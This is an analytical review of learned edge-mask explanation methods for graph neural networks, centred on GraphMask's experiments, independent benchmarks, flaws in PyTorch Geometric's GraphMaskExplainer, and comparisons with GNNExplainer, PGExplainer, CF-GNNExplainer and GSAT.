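| Edge type | Share of all edges | Bottom layer | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name | 8.1 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Same document | 13.2 | 5.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| Coreference | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Complement | 73.5 | 31.9 | 0 | 0 |
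| All types | 100 | 51.6 | 28.8 | 19.6 |

Complement edges matter only in the bottom layer, where Schlichtkrull and colleagues think the network may use them to pool context across documents. De Cao, Aziz and Titov had found little benefit from coreference edges when they removed them from their network, but GraphMask kept some. Only 2.3% of the coreference edges it kept joined mentions with the same name, compared with 32.4% in the whole dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the network uses coreference in the harder cases where matching names is not enough. An ablation that reports one average over all questions could easily miss this.

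GraphMask kept at least one edge from a mention of the question's entity in 92.7% of cases, even though such edges might seem redundant because every node already receives a representation of the question before message passing starts. The share of retained edges on paths from these mentions rose from 11.8% in the bottom layer to 73.8% in the top one. These paths led to the chosen answer in 72.1% of cases and to the average candidate in 69.2%, which suggests that the network also gathers evidence about the alternatives. A mask fitted to the known answer would probably not keep the paths to those alternatives.

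Some of the apparent detail in these masks may come from simple rules about edge types. If the 27% of messages retained is measured across all three layers, it equals 81% of one layer's messages, and the middle layer's share of that is about 23% of a layer. Edges between mentions with the same name or in the same document make up 21.3% of the graph. Allowing for differences in averaging, the middle layer therefore seems to keep practically every edge of those two types and no others. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that 98% of the retained middle-layer edges had their reverse edge retained too, and they infer that two-way exchange between mentions is crucial. But both edge types are symmetric, so keeping all of their edges would produce such a figure whether or not the network needed both directions.

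To check whether the masks depend on chance, the researchers trained GraphMask with five random seeds and measured agreement between the runs using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They got 0.65. If each run keeps 27% of the messages, two runs agree on about 86% of messages, compared with 61% by chance, and about a quarter of the messages kept by one run are dropped by another. The broad pattern is therefore more dependable than any single edge. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the masks are faithful to the model, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

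The accuracy figures are also limited because they compare the masked network's answers with the correct answers, not with the original network's answers, 41% of which were wrong. Two networks can be equally accurate and still disagree on many questions. GraphMask's limit on the average divergence makes large-scale disagreement unlikely, but the percentage of unchanged answers would have been a better measure of faithfulness.

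### Comparing layers

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had no known correct attributions to check against, so they compared the methods by layer. They removed all the edges in one layer at a time and measured the model's accuracy, then calculated the share of each method's total attribution that went to that layer.

| Layer | Accuracy without it | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
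| Bottom | 33.1% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 51.6% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 11.9% | 33.0% | 28.8% |
| Top | 52.0% | 83.8% | 55.7% | 19.6% |

Dropping the bottom layer reduced accuracy by 25.9 points, and dropping the top layer reduced it by 7.0. Of the three methods, only GraphMask ranks the bottom layer above the top. But when GraphMask was fitted to each example separately, 0.4% of the edges it retained were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top.

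GNNExplainer's masks show hindsight bias in a real network. In most cases they kept only top-layer edges that pointed to the predicted answer, and a suitable combination of those edges was enough to reproduce the prediction. Integrated gradients scores low on the bottom layer for a different reason: it tends to undervalue edges whose information has to travel far.

This is reasonable evidence against the other two methods, but it supports GraphMask less than it appears to from the table. The comparison checks layers, not individual edges, so a mask that kept the same number of bottom-layer messages at random would get the same 51.6%. The share also counts all messages equally, regardless of their importance. Complement edges, by far the most common type, account for 31.9 of the 51.6 percentage points. Without them, the bottom layer would have 19.7 points and the top layer 19.6.

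The accuracy losses are also hard to interpret. In another experiment, Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message in all three layers, and the network still scored 45.2%, compared with 33.1% without the bottom layer alone. Removing more information should not improve accuracy. The likely explanation is that the three-layer experiment replaced the messages with baseline vectors, while the single-layer test deleted them and gave the later layers inputs unlike any in training. If so, nearly half of the 25.9-point loss from removing the bottom layer may be damage from the deletion itself. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) studies this kind of discrepancy by scoring the same GNNExplainer edge ranking twice, once by deleting edges from the graph and once by intervening on their messages.

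### Semantic role labelling

The second real application is semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom. In "Mary sold the car", "sold" is the predicate, Mary is the seller and the car is the thing sold. Marcheggiani and Titov's 2017 network passes messages in both directions along the grammatical links between words. Schlichtkrull and colleagues studied two versions of it. One has an LSTM, a network that processes words in order, followed by a single layer of message passing. The other has two layers of message passing and no LSTM.

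For the model with the LSTM, GraphMask kept 4% of the messages, and F1 fell from 87.1 to 86.6. For the model without it, GraphMask kept 16%, and F1 fell from 83.8 to 83.1. Agreement across five seeds was higher than for question answering, with kappas of 0.79 and 0.74.

The retained edges make linguistic sense. Subject and object links dominate for verb predicates, and links to modifiers dominate for noun predicates. GraphMask dropped several common types of link entirely, including those for punctuation and conjunctions, but kept at least 98% of the direct links between a predicate and its roles. In the version with the LSTM, 88% of the retained edges pointed to a word with a predicted role. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that earlier systems for this task also relied on grammatical paths between a predicate and its arguments. These linguistic patterns make the masks plausible but add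 little evidence that they are faithful.

Marcheggiani and Titov's network multiplies every message by a learned gate of its own, so the gate values could also serve as importance scores. They average 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the average. This removed only 42% of the messages but lowered F1 by 16.1%, whereas GraphMask removed 96% with hardly any loss. They conclude that the built-in gates scale the messages and do not filter out useless ones. The comparison may favor GraphMask somewhat, because it replaces removed messages with baseline vectors, which reduce the effect of each removal, and the researchers do not mention any such replacement for the low-gate messages. Even so, a low gate value was clearly a poor sign that the network could do without a message.

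### Dropping the retained messages at random

For all three networks, Schlichtkrull and colleagues randomly removed some of the messages that GraphMask had kept. If many of those messages were superfluous, this would do little harm.

| Messages kept | Question answering, accuracy | Roles with LSTM, F1 | Roles without LSTM, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0 | 87.1 | 83.8 |
| GraphMask's selection | 58.6 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
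| Three quarters of the selection | 55.2 | 83.1 | 74.4 |
| Half of the selection | 52.8 | 74.3 | 66.1 |
| A quarter of the selection | 47.7 | 68.9 | 58.9 |
| None | 45.2 | 63.8 | 56.5 |

For question answering, removing the 73% of messages that GraphMask masked lowered the score by 0.4 points, and removing a random quarter of the rest lowered it by another 3.4. The bottom row shows that all three networks keep most of their performance without any messages, so the question-answering network's 58.6% should be compared with 45.2% rather than with zero. Message passing adds 13.8 points to this network's score, and GraphMask's selection preserves 13.4 of them, or 97%. For role labelling, the selection preserves 98% of the gain with the LSTM and 97% without it.

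These results are strong evidence that the retained messages are sufficient for the prediction, but weaker evidence about whether the network used the messages that GraphMask discarded. If two messages carry the same information, a mask can drop one without changing the prediction, and the other may then appear essential. A random selection of the same number of messages from the whole graph would have been a useful control, because it would show how well the discarded messages can replace the retained ones.

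### Tests by other researchers

GraphMask's developers ran all the experiments described so far, and at least one of them had helped build each of the two language networks. Other researchers have since tested the method on different tasks, with mixed results. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), for instance, applies it to networks that coordinate several agents.

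The independent comparison most favourable to GraphMask is a 2022 experimental survey by Peibo Li, Yixing Yang and colleagues, which has the same main title as the 2020 survey cited earlier, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*. They tested explanation methods on three types of graph network that classify papers in three citation datasets. They measured how many edges each method could remove while keeping the probability of the predicted class within a given percentage of its original value. GraphMask removed more edges than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, another method that learns masks, especially when the permitted change was small. GraphMask was also best overall on conventional fidelity measures, though GNNExplainer beat it in some cases.

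However, the reported GraphMask results come from gates that the researchers trained separately for each example, because these did better than amortised ones. In the star test, amortisation had instead raised F1 from 41.2 to 99.4. The two experiments have different criteria. The citation test favours the smallest set of edges that preserves a prediction, and a method fitted to that one prediction has an advantage in finding it, so hindsight bias would improve the score. The survey does not establish the cause, but its result confirms that GraphMask finds small sufficient sets, not that amortised masks recover the edges a network used.

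Agarwal and colleagues compared nine methods, two of which produced random explanations. They kept the top 25% of edges or features and measured how much the predictions changed for a node and for slightly altered copies of it. On a graph of credit defaulters, GraphMask had the lowest error, 0.012, compared with 0.020 for random edges. On ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph, it had the highest, 0.586, compared with 0.431 for random edges. Random edges had the lowest error on most of the datasets, which raises doubts about the measure as well as the methods. The procedure also sets dropped edges to zero, so it tests GraphMask's ranking of edges without the baseline vectors that its masks rely on. GraphMask had the most stable explanations on both of these graphs, but stability doesn't show that a mask matches the model, since a mask that never changed would be perfectly stable.

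The most negative findings on GraphMask come from Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026). In *Measuring What Matters*, they tested eight methods on ten tasks by removing edges in order of importance and counting how often this damaged the prediction more than removing them in random order. GraphMask's average scores across the four kinds of task ranged from 0.31 to 0.48, below the 0.5 they treat as random, while integrated gradients scored between 0.84 and 1.00. They conclude that practitioners should avoid GraphMask.

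A score below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a ranking is worse than random, because the measure counts ties as failures. If two random orders tied at 38% of the steps, each would score 0.31 against the other. The test also depends on the order of the edges, while GraphMask aims only to separate the edges the network needs from those it doesn't. When its edge scores are close to 0 or 1, the order within each group means little. These points make the result weaker evidence against GraphMask, but they don't explain why removing the edges it ranks highest does so little damage.

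Nerini and colleagues suggest that GraphMask does poorly because it has no access to the inside of the model and relies on random perturbations, but the published method's gates take the network's hidden states and messages as inputs. Their other measurements also look unlike amortised GraphMask. Repeated explanations of the same prediction differed noticeably, and each took between 3 and 12 seconds on average, whereas a trained gate network should need only two quick runs of the model and return the same scores every time. They seem to have trained new gates for each explanation. Their benchmark software builds on PyTorch Geometric, so the poor scores may partly reflect that library's version of GraphMask.

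## Does the PyTorch Geometric version compute what the paper describes?

For many users, the easiest way to run GraphMask is PyTorch Geometric's `GraphMaskExplainer` class, which needs only a trained network and an input graph. Its source code departs from the GraphMask paper at almost every stage, although its documentation describes the class as the model from that paper. For many common networks, the class returns a mask from gates that it never trained.

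The details below come from the source code of PyTorch Geometric 2.6.0. Version 2.4.0 and a September 2025 copy of the latest source in the PyTorch Geometric documentation depart from the paper in the same ways. Version 2.4.0 differs mainly in having a padding step that would fail at a network's third layer. Entry 8401 in OpenI's copy of the changelog, about the class and networks with more than two layers, probably refers to this step.

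Release 2.7.0 still includes the class, according to Debian's *File* page for that release (Debian is a Linux distribution that packages the library). The test file for the class is 7,286 bytes in Debian's packages of both 2.6.1 and 2.7.0, which suggests but doesn't prove that the class did not change between them. According to PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain* page, the whole explanation module "may not be stable".

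### Training on a single input

In the paper, one gate network learns from many graphs and then explains new ones. The instructions for the code by Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov likewise include a separate step to train and validate GraphMask after training the model. In PyTorch Geometric, every call creates new gates with random weights and fits them to the one input being explained. The default is 100 epochs (here, training steps) per layer, and each epoch runs the network once normally and once with masking. Explaining one prediction of a two-layer network therefore takes 400 runs, compared with two for an already trained gate network.

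This removes most of the protection against hindsight bias. Some remains because all the edges in a layer still share one gate network. On the star with three black edges and two blue ones, the gates must still treat all the black edges alike, but they can drop both blue ones, which is enough to get "yes" for this one star.

A user could restore some amortisation by merging many graphs into one disconnected graph and explaining them in a single call. The same gates would then have to work for all the graphs, but a later call would still train the gates from scratch.

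The balance between a small mask and an accurate output also works differently. In the paper, the multiplier $\lambda$ grows for as long as the average divergence exceeds the tolerance. PyTorch Geometric updates its multiplier at the end of each epoch, but then creates a new one at the start of the next epoch with the default value of 0.55, so the update has no effect. The code passes this value through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, which gives a fixed weight of 1.005. Leaving out constant terms, the objective is

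$$5\sum_k \bar p_k + 1.005\,\max(0,\ \ell - 0.03)$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average chance that a gate in layer $k$ is non-zero, and $\ell$ is the loss between the masked output and the target.

Training therefore no longer enforces the tolerance of 0.03. Suppose the network chooses between two classes and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which is 0 when the network is fully confident in the target class and 0.69 when it gives both classes equal probability. Going from full confidence to equal probabilities adds 0.67 to the objective. Lowering the average chance in one layer by 13 percentage points subtracts the same amount, so training can easily sacrifice the prediction for a smaller mask. Users can adjust the starting value only between 0 and 1, which keeps the weight between 0.69 and 1.31. Lowering the penalty scaling from its default of 5 has more effect.

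In the paper's staged training, a layer has no gates until training reaches it. PyTorch Geometric trains the top layer first but applies gates to every layer from the start. In a large graph, an untrained gate whose location is near 2, the starting bias, drops its message about 12% of the time. The top layer therefore learns from messages that random gates in the lower layers have already altered.

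### Changes to the network being explained

In the paper's masked run, a message with an open gate passes through unchanged. If every gate is open, the output is the same as the original. PyTorch Geometric first applies layer normalisation to each message and then a ReLU:

$$m \;\mapsto\; \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}(m))$$

This happens even in the ordinary run from which the gates get their inputs. Layer normalisation removes differences in scale, so the messages (4, 2) and (40, 20) both become approximately (1, −1), and the ReLU turns both into (1, 0). A message with only one entry always becomes 0, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean. The node that received 2, −2 and 1 would then receive three zeros and output "no" where the original network outputs "yes".

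If a mask reproduces the original answer under these conditions, that shows the modified network can produce the answer from the messages the mask keeps, but not that the original network can. The ReLU may come from the model for the star task, where Schlichtkrull and colleagues apply one to each message, but there it is part of the model being explained.

The replacement for a dropped message also differs. The paper learns a baseline vector with a separate value for each entry, while PyTorch Geometric creates a single number and adds it to every entry. This looks like a mistake, because the code sets the number's starting range from the message length, as one would for a vector. One repeated number usually can't imitate a typical message, so it does less to prevent the unusual inputs that the baseline is meant to avoid.

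The class also returns a node-feature mask, which the paper's method does not have. The idea may come from *Model-agnostic Graph Explainability from Scratch*, a separate project by fork123aniket that extends GraphMask with such a mask and links to the PyTorch Geometric class. The PyTorch Geometric code gives the mask random values, freezes them along with all the other parameters, and never unfreezes them, so they carry no information about which features matter. Every masked run still multiplies the input features by the sigmoid of these values. Most of the results lie between 0.475 and 0.525, so this roughly halves the inputs.

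The modified message function stays attached to the network after the call. Later predictions from the same object can therefore differ from those it made before the explanation, and the modified network may compute the target for a second explanation. The call also leaves the network's weights frozen, which would disrupt further training.

GraphMask's leftover message function can also invalidate later tests of other methods. In Debian's copy of version 2.6.1, the library's `set_masks` function stores an edge mask in the attribute `_edge_mask`. GraphMask's message function never reads this attribute, so if `set_masks` is used on the same object, a mask of all zeros gives the same output as a mask of all ones. Calling `clear_masks` switches off explanation mode but does not restore the original message function, so the problem returns with the next call to `set_masks`.

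### Gates that the optimiser never updates

The most serious problem is an error that occurs when vectors don't match the lengths set in the code. The first set of gates is built for node states of the layer's input length and messages of its output length. But some layers, such as the library's GCNConv, multiply the node states by their weights before sending them. If such a layer takes 1,433 features per node and produces 16, the gates receive node states with 16 entries instead of 1,433, which causes the error.

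The code catches the error and builds a new set of gates with different lengths. But it has already created the optimiser with the parameters of the old gates. The new gates start out frozen. Training later unfreezes those in the lower layers but never changes their weights, because their parameters aren't in the optimiser. Training still runs for the full number of epochs without any warning, because the multiplier supplies a gradient even when the gates do not.

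The final mask then comes from a randomly initialised network. This is fairly common, since the first layer of a graph network often changes the length of the node states. The gates do train if every layer has equal input and output lengths.

### How scores become a mask

To turn scores into a hard mask, the code takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest score in a layer and opens only the gates that score above it. If $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the clipped scores, gate $i$ is open when

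$$s_i > \tfrac12\big(\min_j s_j + \max_j s_j\big)$$

The lowest score never exceeds this midpoint, so every layer has at least one closed gate. If all the scores are equal, none exceeds the midpoint and every gate closes. The table compares the midpoint with a fixed threshold of 0.5 for a layer with three edges.

| Scores | Midpoint | Gates in PyTorch Geometric | Gates with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
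| 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.75 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.06 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0.98 | 0.99 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The class therefore cannot report that a network needs every message in a layer. If it assigns all of them the highest possible score, it reports that the network needs none. (Some layers also send each node a message from itself. These count towards the midpoint, but the class leaves them out of the final mask, so the one closed gate may not be visible there.)

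Clipping also makes equal scores more likely. For the final mask, the code passes each location through a sigmoid, stretches the result to the range −0.2 to 1.2, and clips it to between 0 and 1. Every location above 1.79 becomes exactly 1, and every location below −1.79 becomes exactly 0. The starting bias of 2 is above the upper threshold, so a gate network whose outputs stay near zero can produce a mask of all 1s, which removes no edges.

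The same rule applies during training. At location 2, a sampled gate has an 80.3% chance of being exactly 1. With three edges, there is a 52% chance that all three gates are exactly 1, and the code then closes them all. Training on a small graph therefore often starts with every message dropped, although the paper describes starting with open gates as essential.

The gates are trained on inputs from unmasked runs. To compute the final scores, however, the code reuses the node states and messages from the last masked run instead of running the network again. In that run, random gates had already replaced some messages and the feature mask had roughly halved the inputs. The edge mask can therefore depend on the last random draw, and this alone can make two explanations of the same prediction differ.

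Finally, the class averages the hard masks of all the layers into one mask. In a two-layer network, each edge gets 0, 0.5 or 1. A reader can't tell from a 0.5 which layer used the edge, and so can no longer trace paths through the layers. The average is also a soft mask, which the code never tests on a network.

### Results published as "GraphMask"

Results for `GraphMaskExplainer`, whether good or bad, are evidence about that class and only weak evidence about the amortised algorithm in the paper. The paper's own experiments are unaffected, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran them with their own code.

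The benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, whose software builds on PyTorch Geometric, most clearly calls for caution. Its explanations were slow and varying, as the class's are, and the class could also account for the low scores. The test depends on how the mask ranks the edges, but a mask from a two-layer network has only three distinct values, so most edges are tied. If the networks changed the length of their node states, the gates may also have been untrained. These problems would affect the benchmark only if it used the class without correcting it, so they are a reason to repeat the test rather than dismiss it. The multi-agent coordination study mentioned earlier needs the same check of which implementation it used.

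Anyone who wants to rely on a mask from the class can test for the main problems directly:

- Run the explainer on two fresh copies of the network with the same random seed, once with 1 epoch per layer and once with 100, and compare the gate weights. If they are identical, the gates never trained.
- Compare the network's predictions before and after a call. Use a fresh copy for each explanation, and another for measuring how good the mask is.
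- Ignore the node-feature mask, and treat an edge mask of all zeros as a possible failure of the threshold.
- Apply the mask to an untouched copy of the network and check that the prediction survives. Then do the same with random masks that keep equally many edges.

The last test matters most because it does not depend on how the class computed the mask. Researchers who need a separate mask for each layer, or gates trained on many graphs, should start from the authors' code instead. It includes an option that compares GraphMask's masks with the correct ones on the star task, so they can check their installation before moving on to their own network.

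## How do other learned edge masks work?

The methods most similar to GraphMask also learn a weight for each edge by gradient descent. They differ mainly in whether the mask must preserve the prediction or change it, whether it is fitted to one example or many, and what information the gates receive.

### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues published the year before GraphMask, fits a separate mask to each prediction. It gives every edge an adjustable number, turns that number into a weight between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, and multiplies the edge's entry in the adjacency matrix by the weight. Every layer uses the same masked matrix, so the mask can't show that a network used an edge in layer 1 but not in layer 2.

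The objective comes from mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Leaving out node features, GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph $G_S$ that maximises

$$MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

The entropy $H$ measures the network's uncertainty about the class $Y$. The first term is constant because the network is fixed, so the method minimises the second term, the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only the subgraph.

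Taken literally, this rewards confidence in any class. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 on the full graph, its entropy is 0.61. A subgraph on which it gives "no" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of only 0.06, so it would count as an excellent explanation of the "yes". The loss that Ying and colleagues propose for explaining a particular class avoids this by fixing the class to the original prediction $\hat y$:

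$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(Y = \hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big)$$

This loss keeps falling when the network becomes more confident than it was originally. For example, if the probability of "yes" is the sigmoid of the sum of a node's messages, the node that receives 2, −2 and 1 has a probability of 0.73 with all three messages and 0.95 without the −2. GNNExplainer can therefore lower its loss by dropping the −2, even if dropping edges earns no reward. In GraphMask, the same change would produce a divergence of 0.27, nine times the tolerance of 0.03. GNNExplainer's mask is better read as the evidence for a prediction than as all the edges that influenced it.

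The soft weights come from an approximation, which is needed because there are too many subgraphs to test. The method treats each edge as an independent random event and runs the network once on the average graph, instead of averaging the network's output over random subgraphs. Jensen's inequality would justify this if the network were convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it is not, and rely on their observation that the optimisation usually finds good explanations anyway.

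The size penalty, one of two penalties that shape the mask, adds 0.005 times the sum of the mask to the loss. For the three-message node, keeping the 1 as well as the 2 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.95 and lowers the loss by 0.078, so the mask keeps both. With a coefficient above 0.078, it would keep only the 2. The number of edges in an explanation therefore depends on this coefficient, which is not part of the network.

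The entropy penalty discourages intermediate weights. For a weight $m$ it is

$$-m\log m - (1-m)\log(1-m)$$

which is 0.69 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.06 at 0.99. Its gradient pushes weights above 0.5 upwards and weights below 0.5 downwards. A sigmoid never reaches exactly 0, however, so the method still needs a threshold. Ying and colleagues chose the highest threshold that left an explanation of at least a given size, then kept the connected part around the node. On synthetic graphs with a planted pattern, they set the size to that of the pattern. A user with real data does not have this information.

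GNNExplainer also learns a mask over node features. It replaces a dropped feature with values drawn from the data, because a feature value of zero can be informative, but it sets the weight of a dropped edge to zero.

Each explanation takes 100 to 300 training steps, all aimed at one known output. This can lead to hindsight bias. On the star graphs, GNNExplainer found only about 17% of the relevant edges.

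### PGExplainer

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, proposed an amortised alternative called PGExplainer. It runs the trained network on the full graph and collects each node's final embedding $z$, the state after the last layer. A small network shared by all edges and all examples then computes a location for each edge:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j]\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v]\big)$$

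The first form explains predictions about whole graphs. The second explains the prediction for a node $v$ and includes $v$'s embedding because an edge can matter to the prediction for one node but not for another.

During training, PGExplainer samples each edge's weight $\hat e_{ij}$ with the same sigmoid formula as GraphMask, taking $\omega_{ij}$ as the location. It leaves out GraphMask's stretching and clipping, so the weights stay soft. Its temperature is also much higher, falling from 5 to 2, while GraphMask's is 1/3. For an edge at location 0, 90% of the sampled weights lie between 0.36 and 0.64 at a temperature of 5, and between 0.19 and 0.81 at a temperature of 2. Luo and colleagues found that high temperatures worked well because nearly discrete weights can hinder training. The drawback is that training mostly tests graphs with many weakened messages, while the final explanation is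 a hard subgraph of the top-ranked edges.

PGExplainer's loss is the cross-entropy between the original class probabilities and the masked ones. It is lowest when the two match, so unlike GNNExplainer's loss, it does not reward extra confidence. PGExplainer has no equivalent of GraphMask's tolerance. It adds size and entropy penalties with fixed coefficients of 0.05 and 1. The size penalty as printed is the sum of the absolute values of $\omega$, which would pull every edge towards a probability of 0.5. Luo and colleagues describe it as a penalty on edge weights, so they probably meant the sum of $\hat e$.

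PGExplainer differs from GraphMask most in its use of final embeddings, which contain information about the answer. Suppose it has to explain nodes that add up their messages and output "yes" for a positive sum, and suppose each sender's embedding reveals what it sends. The shared network could learn to drop negative messages when the receiving node's embedding indicates "yes", and positive messages when it indicates "no". This rule preserves the answer on every example, so it incurs no penalty for changed answers, however many examples are used in training. Yet the node always adds up messages of both signs. GraphMask's gates can't follow this rule in a one-layer network because they don't receive the sum.

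PGExplainer's gates also don't receive the message as input, whereas GraphMask's do. In the star graphs, every outer node has the same state and only the messages carry the colours, so PGExplainer as published would have to give all the edges of a star the same weight. It could not separate the queried colours from the rest.

PGExplainer's main practical advantage is speed. Luo and colleagues report that it produces explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting training time. They consider this exclusion fair because a few training examples are enough for reasonably good results. In their tests, accuracy rose and varied less as they increased the number of training examples towards 30.

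### How stable are the results?

The usual accuracy measure for these methods is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the correct pattern gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. A random ranking has an AUC of 50%. Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer's AUC was up to 24.7% higher than GNNExplainer's on graph classification. They ran PGExplainer ten times, but on one trained graph network per dataset.

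Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, repeated the comparison with a newly trained graph network for each of ten runs. BA-2Motifs contains synthetic graphs, each with one of two planted shapes. Mutag contains molecules, with nitro and amino groups marked as the correct explanation for mutagenicity. MNIST-75sp contains handwritten digits converted to graphs. The table gives the mean AUC and standard deviation. The last column is GSAT, their own method, which trains the mask and the network together.

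| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GraphMask | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 98.7 ± 0.6 |
| Mutag | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 99.6 ± 0.5 |
| MNIST-75sp | 59.0 ± 2.0 | 69.3 ± 4.3 | 73.1 ± 6.4 | 83.4 ± 1.0 |

PGExplainer lost its advantage over GNNExplainer on Mutag, where a run one standard deviation below its average would score 44, worse than chance. Miao and colleagues say their GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scores are lower than Luo and colleagues' because they did not select a favourable graph network to explain.

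They also found that longer training could make the masks worse. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask favoured the marked chemical groups during the first 5 to 10 epochs, while their training loss was still high. As the loss then fell, the AUC fell too, which Miao and colleagues call overfitting. But AUC relies on an answer key, so it has the weakness noted for the star task. If the graph network partly relied on other bonds, a more faithful mask would score lower. Miao and colleagues also developed a competing method. Even so, a spread of 17 points is a good reason not to trust a PGExplainer result from one trained network.

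*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) retrains both the graph network and the explainer with ten different seeds, because graph networks trained from different starting points can differ substantially in robustness. It does this across five datasets and five existing explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) adds controls for the importance of different metrics, and evaluates explanations for fidelity, interpretability and stability. In its experiments on one dataset, doubling the explanation budget from 6 to 12 multiplied PGExplainer's stability score by about 1.5 under one similarity index and by about 4 under another. Stability scores are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same index and budget.

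### CF-GNNExplainer

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) learns the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a node's predicted class. This directly shows how to change a prediction, unlike a mask that preserves it.

CF-GNNExplainer starts with every edge in place and an adjustable number for each. It applies a sigmoid, keeps edges with a value of at least 0.5 and deletes the others, so each candidate is a hard mask. For the node $v$ and its altered version $\bar v$, the loss is

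$$\mathcal L = -\mathbf 1\big[f(v) = f(\bar v)\big]\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NLL}}\big(f(v),\, g(\bar v)\big) + \beta\, d(v, \bar v)$$

Here $f$ is the trained network, and $g$ is the same network with the adjustable mask applied to its edges. $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the negative log of the probability that $g$ gives to the original class, and $d$ is the number of deleted edges. While the prediction stays the same, the first term rewards a lower probability for the original class. Once the prediction changes, the first term is zero and the second favours restoring edges. The method runs for 500 steps in these experiments and records the smallest deletion it finds that changes the prediction. It also recalculates the number of neighbours after each deletion, which affects the strength of the remaining messages in a graph convolutional network.

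The smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a prediction can differ from the smallest set that is enough to preserve it. Suppose a node adds three messages, 2, 1 and 1, and compares the sum with a threshold.

| Node outputs "yes" if | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest deletion that gives "no" |
|---|---|---|
| the sum is greater than 2 | the 2 and either 1 | the 2 |
| the sum is greater than 1 | the 2 | the 2 and either 1 |

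With the higher threshold, deleting the 2 changes the output, but the 2 alone can't produce a "yes". With the lower threshold, the 2 alone produces a "yes", but deleting it doesn't change the output because the other two messages also add up to 2. None of the four answers includes all three edges, although the node adds up all three messages in both cases.

Lucic and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets where a node's class depends on a planted pattern. For comparison, they ranked the edges with GNNExplainer and deleted as many from the top as the pattern contained.

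| Dataset | Predictions changed by CF-GNNExplainer | Average edges deleted | Predictions changed by deleting GNNExplainer's edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.1 | 45% |
| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.5 | 65% |
| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.4 | 18% |

The comparison mostly confirms that the two methods answer different questions, as Lucic and colleagues point out. CF-GNNExplainer's failures are more informative, because they show that finding no suitable deletion is not evidence that a prediction is robust. The method found none for 39% of BA-Shapes nodes, but one existed for each of them, since random deletion changed the prediction for every node in all three datasets. On BA-Shapes, random deletion removed about 503 edges on average.

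Lucic and colleagues also argue that methods that look for relevant subgraphs, in which they include GraphMask, require the user to choose the subgraph's size in advance. This is true of GNNExplainer's thresholding, but with GraphMask the user sets how much the output may change, and training determines the size.

A small deletion may also be fragile, since a slightly different graph might need a different deletion. According to *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), RCExplainer looks for a more robust set of edges by modelling the regions in which the network gives each answer.

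### Masks trained together with the network

The masks described above are post-hoc, whereas GSAT, short for Graph Stochastic Attention, is a self-interpretable design. A graph network first reads the whole graph and gives each edge a probability $p$. Training randomly keeps or drops each edge according to its probability, and the same graph network then makes a prediction from the resulting graph. The loss combines the prediction error with a penalty for each edge:

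$$p\log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

With the default $r = 0.7$, the penalty is 0 when an edge's probability of being kept is 0.7, 0.36 when it is 1 and 1.20 when it is 0. An irrelevant edge therefore tends towards a 70% chance of being kept rather than towards deletion. If randomly dropping an edge would harm the prediction, training raises its probability towards 1. The edges with the highest probabilities form the explanation. Unlike size penalties, this method does not rely on the assumption that a good explanation is small.

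Miao and colleagues argue that a network trained on whole graphs may fail to use the information in a subgraph, even when the subgraph contains everything needed for the prediction. This puts masks learned after the network is trained at a disadvantage. Training the mask and the network together lets the network adapt to partial graphs.

The gains in AUC are large, as the earlier table shows, and come with little loss of accuracy. Adding GSAT to the same type of network raised accuracy from 95.7% to 96.2% on the digit graphs, and from 39.9% to 52.7% on synthetic graphs with misleading correlations in the training data. On a molecular dataset, the score fell only from 76.7 to 76.5. These results are evidence against the view that self-interpretable networks have to be less accurate.

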